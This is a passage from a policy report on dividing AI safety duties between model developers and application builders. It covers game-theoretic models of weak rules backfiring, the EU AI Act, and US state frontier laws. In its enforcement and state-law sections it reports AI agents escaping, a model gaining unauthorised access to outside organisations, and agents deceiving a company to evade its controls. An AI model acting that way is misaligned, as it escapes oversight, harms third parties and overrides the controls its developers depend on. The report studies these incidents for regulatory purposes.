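Williams and colleagues compare modified models with generic drugs and modified aircraft. The maker of a generic drug must show regulators that the drug has the same active ingredient, form and strength as the original. A company that wants to alter a certified aircraft, for example by adding fuel-saving wingtips, needs a supplemental certificate. To get one, it must test how the new part affects the safety of the whole aircraft. In both industries, small changes need less scrutiny than large ones.

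The aircraft comparison fits AI better, because a downstream developer sets out to change the original, while a generic manufacturer tries to copy it. A new part can also be sound on its own and still make the aircraft unsafe, just as harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. But aviation regulators have certified the original aircraft, so they can check whether a change makes it less safe. An AI regulator could only do the same if the upstream developer had assessed its model properly, which is another reason to begin upstream. The regulator also could not certify each of the hundreds of thousands of models on Hugging Face, so it would have to allow most small changes without review.

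### Hosted models and published weights

The upstream developer can enforce many of these limits only while the model runs on its own servers. If it corrects a hosted model, products that use the current version receive the correction without any work by their builders. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it, although it is unclear from that case how much other companies' products improved.

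A bad change to a model spreads just as fast to the products built on it. In the earlier triage example, a developer made its model more cautious about poisons, and the hospital's tool stopped ranking a poisoned patient. Williams and colleagues recommend clear version numbers, so that builders and regulators can tell which model a product uses. A builder that stays on an old version avoids such surprises but also misses repairs.

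Filtered models can still use information that someone gives them. This is a weakness of filtering, but it can also be useful when the developer hosts the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter sensitive research out of the training data and let only trusted users connect the model to a library of it. The model could then help a vaccine laboratory with work that it couldn't help other users with. This restriction wouldn't work with an open-weight model, since anyone who had the documents could give them to the model.

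The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it, so a correction helps only if each builder hears about it, replaces the old model and tests the product again. A criminal will keep using the old one. But a hospital that runs its own copy won't have the model change unexpectedly, and Williams and colleagues note that someone who holds the weights may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of their own changes.

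Safety work before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, because the developer gets only one chance at it. But a regulator would learn too little from a dangerous-capability evaluation of the model as published. Testers should also try to restore any knowledge the developer removed, and see what the model can do when given documents containing that knowledge. If either makes the model seriously dangerous, the developer should keep the weights private, even if the filtered version scored well.

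## How to share the burden between model makers and application builders

Even when an application builder can rely on some of the upstream developer's tests, lawmakers must decide how much safety work to require of each company. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that frontier developers can't and shouldn't manage AI's risks alone, and that managing risks in the industries that use AI is just as important. But if a developer knows that the law requires its customers to make their products safe, it has less reason to spend its own money on safety.

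*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study how a model maker and an application builder would respond to a rule and to each other.

### A weak rule that makes a product less safe

Their model has a regulator and two companies. G is the general-purpose developer upstream, and D is a specialist downstream that adapts G's model for one field, such as emergency triage. Events happen in this order:

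1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level (a floor) for G, for D or for both.
2. G and D agree how to divide the revenue.
3. G builds the model to some level of safety, or drops out.
4. D makes the product safer, leaves it as it is, or drops out.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies divide as agreed.

If either company drops out, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies choose, and their profits are:

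U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

U_G and U_D are the profits of G and D. β₀ is the safety of the model when G hands it over, and β₁ is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue r, of which G receives a share δ and D receives the rest. c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the formulas square each company's contribution, doubling a contribution quadruples its cost.

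Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and that the companies split the revenue equally. D, which moves last, earns 0.5 from each extra unit of safety, so it adds 0.25, the point beyond which more safety would cost it more than it earns. For the same reason, G builds the model to a safety level of 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

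Now the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for D alone, slightly below the product's current safety. D must now reach 0.49 even if G invests nothing. In that case, D receives 0.245, spends almost all of it on safety and keeps about 0.005, which is just enough to stop it from dropping out. G earns 0.245 without spending anything, so it stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

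In this example, any floor for D between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Safety falls most, by a quarter, when the floor is just above 0.375. With a floor below 0.375, G would lose too much revenue by leaving all the work to D, so it invests as before.

Laufer and colleagues call this effect backfiring and prove that it doesn't depend on these numbers. Whenever both companies receive some of the revenue and costs rise in this way, there is a floor for D that makes the product less safe, and it is below the level of safety the companies would have reached without rules. A floor just below that level costs G very little revenue but lets it pass work on to D. In the example, G gives up 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs.

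The example fixes the revenue share at one half, but the companies in the paper bargain over it after they learn about the rule. If they choose the share that maximizes their total profit, a floor of 0.49 raises G's share from 50% to about 88%. G then builds the model to 0.245, almost as much as before, and earns 0.37, while D only breaks even. The product still ends up at 0.49. Simulations by Laufer and colleagues suggest that the floor also backfires under other common ways of bargaining.

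### Why floors for both companies can raise profits

Other rules have very different effects in the same example, with the revenue again split equally.

| Floor | Safety of G's model | Safety of the product | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for D | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 for D | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for G | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
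| 0.5 for G and 1.0 for D | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Floors of 0.5 for G and 1.0 for D double the product's safety and raise both companies' profits. This is possible because each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it. Without the floors, each therefore does half as much as would be best for the two together.

The companies could promise each other to do more, but D would have reason to break its promise. Once G had built the model to 0.5, D would earn 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75 and only 0.25 by continuing to 1.0. If D stopped at 0.75, G would earn 0.125. G can foresee this, so it wouldn't make the investment. A legal floor for each company makes both promises enforceable.

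A second theorem generalises this result. For any division of revenue that gives both companies a share, a regulator can increase both companies' profits by raising G's floor slightly above the level G would choose without rules and raising D's by twice as much. Each company gains because it receives revenue from the other's extra work but pays only for its own. In the example, floors of 0.26 and 0.52 raise each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.1924. Laufer and colleagues suggest this could help explain why some companies openly call for regulation.

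A contract might achieve the same result without a regulator. The companies in the model can agree only to split revenue by a fixed percentage, but Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts could have different effects. For example, D could agree to pay G a penalty if the finished product falls below 1.0.

A floor of 1.0 on D alone would reach the same safety level of 1.0 as the two floors, because G would have to build the model to about 0.29 to keep D from dropping out. D would only break even, while G would earn 0.414, well above the 0.25 it earns with two floors. An upstream developer might therefore lobby for strict rules on its own customers. In this version of the model, the advantage of two floors over a single strict floor on D is that the companies earn more in total and D keeps some of it.

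Setting floors for both G and D can still backfire if the floors are weak. For example, with floors of 0.1 for G and 0.45 for D, G would cut its work to 0.1 and the product would reach only 0.45.

### Performance, and more than one customer

Companies also care how well a product does its job. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), the published version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let G and D invest in performance as well as safety. Investing in one can raise or lower the cost of the other. The researchers prove that if costs rise as before and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without rules, some weak floor for D backfires. If the market gave the companies no reason to invest in safety, a floor could not backfire, because safety would already be zero.

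A floor for G alone never backfires, because D has no floor for G to exploit. In an illustration with health, legal and financial products, a floor for G makes all three slightly safer. But it can't achieve as much as floors for both companies, because D still adds only as much safety as the market rewards. In the simpler example above, G would drop out if its floor rose beyond about 0.68, so a rule for G alone could not raise the product's safety above about 0.93.

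The rule also affects how the companies divide the work. When safety and performance strongly interfere with each other, a floor for G alone leads G to work on safety and D on performance. A floor for D alone has the opposite effect. Laufer and colleagues find that G exceeds its safety floor when the two kinds of work help each other.

They also simulated 49,686 games with different floors and revenue shares. When the companies could bargain over the share, rules backfired in a narrow range of cases and reduced safety modestly, while a wider range of rules made both companies better off. The result is therefore a reason to avoid weak rules that apply mainly to application builders, but it doesn't justify leaving application builders unregulated.

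A developer usually has many customers, and the same formulas suggest that this creates another problem. Suppose G supplies one company that makes a product for hospitals and another that makes a product for law firms, and takes half the revenue from each. Without rules, G builds the model to a safety level of 0.50, because a safer model earns it money from both products. Each customer adds 0.25, so both products reach 0.75.

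The regulator then requires the hospital product to reach 0.90. That product will now be equally safe whatever G does, so only the legal product gives G a reason to invest, and G cuts its work to 0.25. The legal product falls from 0.75 to 0.50. A strict rule for one sector could therefore make AI less safe in sectors without one. Also requiring at least 0.50 from G would prevent this by keeping the legal product at 0.75.

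### Where real products differ from the model

The theoretical model measures safety with a single number, so the application builder (D) can always make up for safety work that the AI developer (G) leaves undone. In practice, a health-software company's work on its triage tool can't replace the developer's weapons tests, so regulating such tools gives the developer no reason to skip those tests. The developer is more likely to pass on safety work that either company could do, such as making an AI model less likely to invent medical facts.

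In Laufer and colleagues' theoretical model, the application builder also can't make the product less safe, although they acknowledge that fine-tuning sometimes does. When it does, a minimum safety standard for the model maker protects the public less than their theoretical model predicts.

The analysis assumes that both companies know exactly how safe the model is, and that G can predict exactly what D will do. Real companies know much less, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that a company building a system depends on the provider's assurances about the model. If D thinks the model is safer than it is, D may do too little to meet its floor without realising it.

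Assuming perfect compliance is also optimistic. With the floor of 0.49, D earns 0.005 if it complies. If it ignored the rule and added only 0.25, it would earn 0.0625, more than 12 times as much. If G stopped investing because it trusted the regulator to enforce the floor, and D cheated, the product would reach only 0.25, half its level without any rule. Enforcement is harder because there are so many downstream developers, which is another reason to give upstream developers some of the duties.

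In the formulas, safer products earn more money, but customers often can't judge safety well enough to pay for it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* gives the example of DoNotPay, which marketed its product as the "world's first robot lawyer" and falsely claimed that it could replace human legal expertise. A company that earns little from safety will do little safety work without rules, so a weak rule will have little work to displace. This probably applies to much of the work on preventing weapons misuse, since most of the people it protects are not the product's customers.

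The most important thing the example above leaves out is harm to outsiders. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a different model to show that companies check AI systems too little when they bear only part of the losses from failures. Including this harm in the example changes which floors are best. Suppose each unit of safety also prevents a loss of 1 to outsiders. The best level of safety for society as a whole is then 2.0, with G and D each contributing 1.0, but at that level both companies only break even. Their total profit is highest with floors that bring the product to 1.0, so they might support those floors and oppose any that come close to 2.0. Industry support is therefore poor evidence that a rule is strict enough. The gap between the level of safety that is best for the companies and the level that is best for the public would be far larger if the possible harm were a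 pandemic.

Laufer and colleagues say their results show what can happen in a model and are not direct policy prescriptions. In a July 2026 article for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer added that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

### A model in which weak rules do no harm

In a later paper, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. Tsoy considers one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. The firms lose money when the AI model causes an accident, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer unqualified legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can make accidents rarer by training the AI model on more safety data.

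In Tsoy's model, a weak minimum for the firms' safety investment changes nothing, because they already exceed it. A stricter minimum raises total safety investment and never reduces the provider's contribution. A minimum for the provider also never reduces the total, although the firms may invest less in response.

Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model partly to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters a good deal. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies settle the revenue share before G invests, so G can cut its safety work without losing any of its share. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so firms will pay less for access if it leaves more of the work to them.

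The provider may still do too little safety work. Suppose some extra work would save each of ten firms $1 million, and the provider can negotiate flat fees high enough to capture 40% of those savings. It would earn $4 million from the work, so it wouldn't do it at a cost of $5 million, even though the firms would save $10 million in total. The firms would be willing to pay for the work together, but each negotiates separately. Requiring or subsidizing the work would solve this problem, but Tsoy warns that very strict rules could make firms give up on the model or drive the provider out of the market.

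Competition pushes the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, but it also lowers their profits, which can give them less reason to invest at all.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model applies better to ordinary harms, such as bad travel advice, than to catastrophes such as pandemics. The two models differ on whether weak downstream rules do harm, but in both, the upstream developer may invest too little in safety, and requiring a moderate minimum from it makes products safer. The case for giving upstream developers some duties therefore doesn't depend on whether weak downstream rules backfire in practice.

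### Who bears the cost

A company that must obey a rule may pass the cost on to others. If a law requires a developer to do more testing, the developer may charge application builders more, who may in turn charge customers such as hospitals more. Tsoy finds that making the provider liable for accidents has much the same effects as leaving the firms it supplies to bear the losses, since the provider can pass its costs on through its fees. Conversely, a rule for application builders can reduce what they are willing to pay the developer.

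Policies can also move profit along the supply chain in ways policymakers might not expect. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models a provider and two competing firms, and studies consumer benefits, not safety. In this model, policies that make the firms compete harder on quality always benefit consumers, but they raise the provider's profit and lower the firms'. Policies that promote price competition can have the opposite effect on profits, and they benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation costs are high.

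Who bears the burden depends as much on bargaining power as on the wording of the law. A small health-software company that depends on one developer may have to pay a higher fee and still do its own tests, while a large hospital chain could negotiate. A legislature that wants to protect small builders could give more duties to the developer, but it would have to watch whether the developer raises its prices.

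Contracts can't settle the whole question either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a contract can divide losses between a model's provider and its deployer but does not resolve them for the person harmed. It adds that the person who approves an AI system's final step may be exposed to liability when the designer of the component that caused the error is not. In the triage example, a nurse might be held liable for accepting a bad ranking, while the company that caused it would have little reason to prevent another.

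### How to look for backfiring

To find good evidence that a new rule had backfired, researchers would need to know how much the developer and its customers spent on safety before and after the rule, what the customers paid for access, and how safe the finished products were. Much of this information is private. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes earlier work on the "accountability horizon", the limit on how far a company can see along the supply chain beyond those it has contracts with. It also documents the real supply chain instead of assuming its structure, which would help researchers identify which products depend on which models.

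Comparing different uses of one model would reveal more about whether a new rule backfires than comparing a state that has the rule with one that doesn't. The state comparison might miss the effect, because developers usually sell the same model in both. Suppose a new rule covers medical products but not legal ones. Researchers could test successive versions of the underlying model on medical and legal questions. If the rule backfired, the model would become less safe on medical questions, or its safety would improve more slowly on them than on legal ones, while medical software companies spent more to make up the difference.

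That pattern would show that the developer had passed work on, but the finished medical products might still be safer than before. To confirm backfiring, researchers would also have to find that those products were less safe than they would have been without the rule. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, backfiring happens only when the application builder does the minimum, so if the rule had backfired, the products should cluster just above the legal floor. If most were well above it, backfiring would be an unlikely explanation for any decline in safety.

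## How existing laws join rules on models to rules on uses

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum duties for both model makers and application builders, which is roughly the approach that Laufer and colleagues' model supports. The Act's duties on high-risk uses do not yet apply, though. American states have written separate laws for frontier developers and for particular uses, while South Korea covers both in one law under one ministry.

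### The two halves of the EU's AI Act

The Act calls a company that puts a model or system on the market its "provider". Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, but *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a model below the threshold can qualify too. The European Commission can designate one based on, for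 example, its test results or number of users, so the EU can regulate a capable small model that a compute threshold alone would miss.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk and names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the code must report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It does not have to wait for approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

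The other half of the Act regulates uses. A company that sells a system for a listed high-risk purpose must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep records, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and secure. An organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee it, and monitor it for problems.

### The triage tool under both halves

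Suppose the hospital in the earlier triage example is in France. The upstream developer must provide the software company with documents that, in Taylor Wessing's summary, give it a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and let it meet its own duties under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* reproduces the required contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the developer's rules on acceptable use, and information on the training data and how the developer curated them. The software company should therefore be able to find out whether the developer filtered virology out of the data.

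The developer keeps the detailed results of tests for systemic risk in a different set of documents, meant for the AI Office. That is reasonable for weapons tests, since the results may be sensitive and a triage software company has little use for them. But if the developer discovered that its model ranks frequent visitors too low, the software company would learn of it only if the developer considered it a limitation worth mentioning.

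Once the high-risk duties apply, the two companies will also need a written agreement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised this duty and made breaches punishable by fines. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the software company needs to comply fully with the Act. In the United States, the FDA's proposed master file depends on the upstream developer volunteering. The European duty gives a small company more leverage, although it will still have to negotiate the details. The company would be wise to ask for notice of model updates, because otherwise the developer could make its model more cautious about poisons without warning.

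Certain organisations, including public bodies, will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. A public hospital could use its assessment to check whether the triage tool disadvantages homeless people or patients who speak little French, which the upstream developer cannot know.

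### When changing a model brings new duties

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally set the threshold at modifications that use one third of the original training compute. If the original training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original compute would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 3% of the threshold.

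This spares almost every application builder, but it measures the computing used to modify a model rather than the danger of the result. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with far less computing without being treated as its provider. Williams and colleagues' proposed trigger would cover that case because it depends on whether the developer knowingly weakened safeguards.

The rules on systems are much easier to trigger than the rules on models. Someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider, even without altering the model. If a hospital used an ordinary office chatbot to rank emergency patients, the hospital could have all the duties of a company that sells triage software. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's original provider would have to supply documentation, describe known failure modes and give technical access for testing.

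The original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Making such a statement takes almost no effort, so many providers will probably do it. The exemption would be fair to a company that never wanted medical customers, but a hospital that ignored the warning would have duties it could not meet and, in practice, would have to stop using the chatbot for triage.

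### Two supervisors for one product

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but the authority responsible for a triage tool depends on who made it and whether it is a medical device.

| Who makes the triage tool | Supervisor of the model | Supervisor of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A separate software company | AI Office | National authority |
| The model's own developer, if the tool is not a medical device | AI Office | AI Office |
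| The model's own developer, if the tool is a medical device | AI Office | National authority |

National authorities also supervise the hospital, unless it belongs to the same group as the provider. This division keeps medical products with people who understand them. But when a separate company builds the product, neither supervisor sees all of it.

Under the Act, if a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This is one of the most useful connections in the Act, but the national authority must first suspect the model, and a regulator that sees only a few wrong rankings may blame the hospital's data instead.

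If national authorities suspect a company of breaking the rules but only the AI Office can supervise it, as with a model developer that sells its own hiring software, they can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act, and a developer could release several new versions in that time.

Limits on reusing information create another gap. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office may use what it collects with its new powers over systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission also enforces a law on large online platforms, and it can use information collected under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. These limits protect companies from open-ended searches. But if the AI Office found that a chatbot built into a company's social network was harming teenagers, it might need the company's consent before colleagues could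 use the documents it had collected in a case under the platform law.

Most member states were also late in setting up their part of the system. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be the single contact point for supervising AI systems, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

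When an AI tool is also a medical device, the AI Act and medical device law cover similar ground. The Omnibus lets the tool's maker follow the assessment procedure in medical device law and check the AI Act's requirements as part of it. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where AI Act duties can be limited because product law already protects people at least as well. These measures should save a software company from documenting the same risk twice, provided the Commission doesn't mistake a general duty to make safe devices for a specific check on how an AI model behaves.

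### Enforcement against model developers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

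On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office also opened a channel for application builders to report problems with upstream providers. That could help a software company whose supplier won't explain its model, although a company that depends on one supplier may be afraid to complain.

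The escape of OpenAI's agents then tested how early the Act applies. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about evidence that new models are harder to monitor.

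Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers such tests. But in its guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training run, and expects developers to manage systemic risks throughout it. If the lawyers are right, the EU's frontier rules would apply mainly from release and would not cover one of the clearest harms that happen before it. The EU would then have to rely on other laws, such as those against hacking.

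The steps reported by early December were requests for information rather than fines or restrictions. In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further if necessary. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing and test results. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, so it would struggle to check those claims for every large developer.

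### Model rules without the use rules

The high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage, were due to begin on the day the AI Office gained its powers. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028. A triage tool could fall into both categories, and the Omnibus doesn't specify which date would apply, so its maker would be safer assuming December 2027.

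For at least 16 months, therefore, the software company is entitled to documents about the model but does not yet have the high-risk duties under the AI Act that those documents would help it meet. The requirement for a written agreement with the upstream developer is also postponed. Existing law on medical devices, data protection and discrimination still applies to the tool. Fewer other rules apply to a less regulated product, such as software that screens job applicants.

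In the example based on Laufer and colleagues' formulas, a minimum for the model maker alone still made the product safer. The EU's current rules will probably do less for triage than that example suggests, because their strictest duties on model makers concern catastrophes. A developer can comply with those duties by reducing the risks of weapons and cyberattacks, without making its model any better at ranking patients.

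The Omnibus also exempts many products that reach the market before the new dates. Suppose a company sells its first triage tool in November 2027. It can keep selling copies of it after the new date without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it changes the design significantly. If the tool is meant for public authorities, the company must comply by 2 August 2030, but a tool meant only for private hospitals has no such deadline.

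This rule gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements. It causes particular trouble for products built on someone else's model. Replacing the model would probably count as a significant change in design, but it is less clear whether a routine update would. A cautious company might stay on an old model to keep its exemption and miss safety fixes. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating that updates which only correct faults do not end the exemption.

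One of the Act's rules on uses took effect much sooner, on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems intended for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. It applies whatever the size of the underlying model, and its examples of safeguards include cleaning training data and teaching a model to refuse. A rule about one harmful use can therefore require work early in development without relying on a compute threshold.

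### Frontier laws in three American states

California's SB 53, passed in 2025 after the veto of SB 1047, was the first US state law regulating frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act followed, and Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar, except that Illinois requires audits.

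| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Model threshold | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
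| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

In Illinois, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and protects the weights from theft. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessment. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California requires these summaries of internal use too, so the American laws are clearer than the EU's on this point.

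The revenue threshold can miss a company that spends heavily but earns little. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and still not count as large. In Illinois it would have to publish the model's intended uses and any restrictions, and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework or an audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would cover this start-up.

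Illinois also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other major changes towards its threshold, along with the compute used in the original training. Suppose a health-software company fine-tunes a model to read medical notes, and another developer trained that model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company uses very little compute itself, but the modified model's total is above the threshold. On one reading, this makes the company a frontier developer. A small firm would have only the lighter duties, but one with $600 million in revenue might need a plan for catastrophic risks. The EU's one-third rule avoids this result.

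Illinois's auditors will check whether each developer has followed the law and its own framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York initially passed a similar measure. The audits should catch a developer that promises a test and skips it, but not one that promises too little. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues more broadly that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI is campaigning for such a law, but its description fits these three statutes, which mostly require developers to describe their practices and follow them.

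Law firms disagree about how burdensome several state laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork, while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes a de facto national standard. The second view is more convincing for these three laws, because a developer can write one framework for all three states and meet the shortest reporting deadline in each. It still has to report to each state, but repeating a report takes a large company very little work.

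### What the frontier laws leave to other state laws

Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evades control. Suppose a fault in one model leads triage tools in 40 hospitals to delay care, and 60 patients die over a year. The developer would not have to report this as a catastrophe, because the deaths did not come from a single incident and faulty triage is not one of the listed causes.

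The law could miss a dangerous escape. Developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused $1 billion in damage. Under the Illinois law, OpenAI would have had to report a similar attack only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. California's definition is almost the same. A duty to report serious near misses would give regulators more useful warning.

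Other state laws address smaller-scale harms. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against job applicants or employees, and has required them to tell people when they use it in employment decisions. A 2025 Illinois law forbids companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know are children to take breaks. New York also requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. General consumer protection law, which the eight states are using against OpenAI, covers many of the other harms.

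These laws overlap little with the frontier statutes, but few of them help a builder learn about the model it uses. The frontier statutes require developers to publish their reports, so any software company can read them without a contract, an advantage over the EU's private documents. But the reports concern catastrophic risk. If a developer found that its model marked down women's job applications, the Illinois frontier law would not require it to tell employers, who could then break the discrimination law without knowing why.

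Colorado tried to solve this within a use-based law. Its 2024 act on discrimination by AI would have required developers of high-risk systems to tell users about training data, limitations and known risks, and required users to assess the systems' effects. The legislature postponed the act. This approach gives users the information they need, but only if the company that sells the hiring software can get it from the company that trained the model.

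State agencies also have trouble sharing information. In California, reports on catastrophic risks go to the Office of Emergency Services, while from July 2027 chatbot operators will report to the Office of Suicide Prevention on how they handle suicidal users. One company may report to both about the same model. Illinois lets its officials pass reports of critical safety incidents to other state agencies but does not require them to, so a health department there might never hear about a fault that began in the model, even if another agency knew.

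### South Korea's single ministry

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, avoids some of these divisions because the Ministry of Science and ICT administers the Act's duties for both powerful systems and sensitive uses. If a system was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and meets further criteria, its developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and report the results to the ministry. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, and provide for human oversight.

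A company that is unsure whether its product is high-impact can ask the ministry. If it has already taken equivalent measures under another law, such as the law on medical devices, it can count them towards its duties under the Basic Act. The maker of a triage tool would therefore have one ministry to ask and should have to repeat little work. If the ministry found faults in several products built on one model, it could connect the faults without requesting files from another AI regulator.

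That advantage depends on the ministry receiving good information, and companies have little financial reason to provide it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a frontier developer spends on one careful safety test, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A hospital supplier might still comply to protect its reputation.

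## Approval before release in the United States

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to describe their precautions and follow them. In the summer of 2026 the federal government went further and began to influence which models the public could use and when. Congress had passed no law for this purpose. Nobody had settled how a developer could appeal, or what should happen to businesses that relied on a model the government stopped.

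### From a voluntary review to a takedown

Because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, the White House decided that it needed to see such models early. It first drafted an order for a 90-day review. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump dropped that draft because he feared it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly helped to delay the order and withdrew his opposition once the review was shortened to 30 days.

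Trump issued the order on 2 June. It asks developers to let the government assess models under development. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

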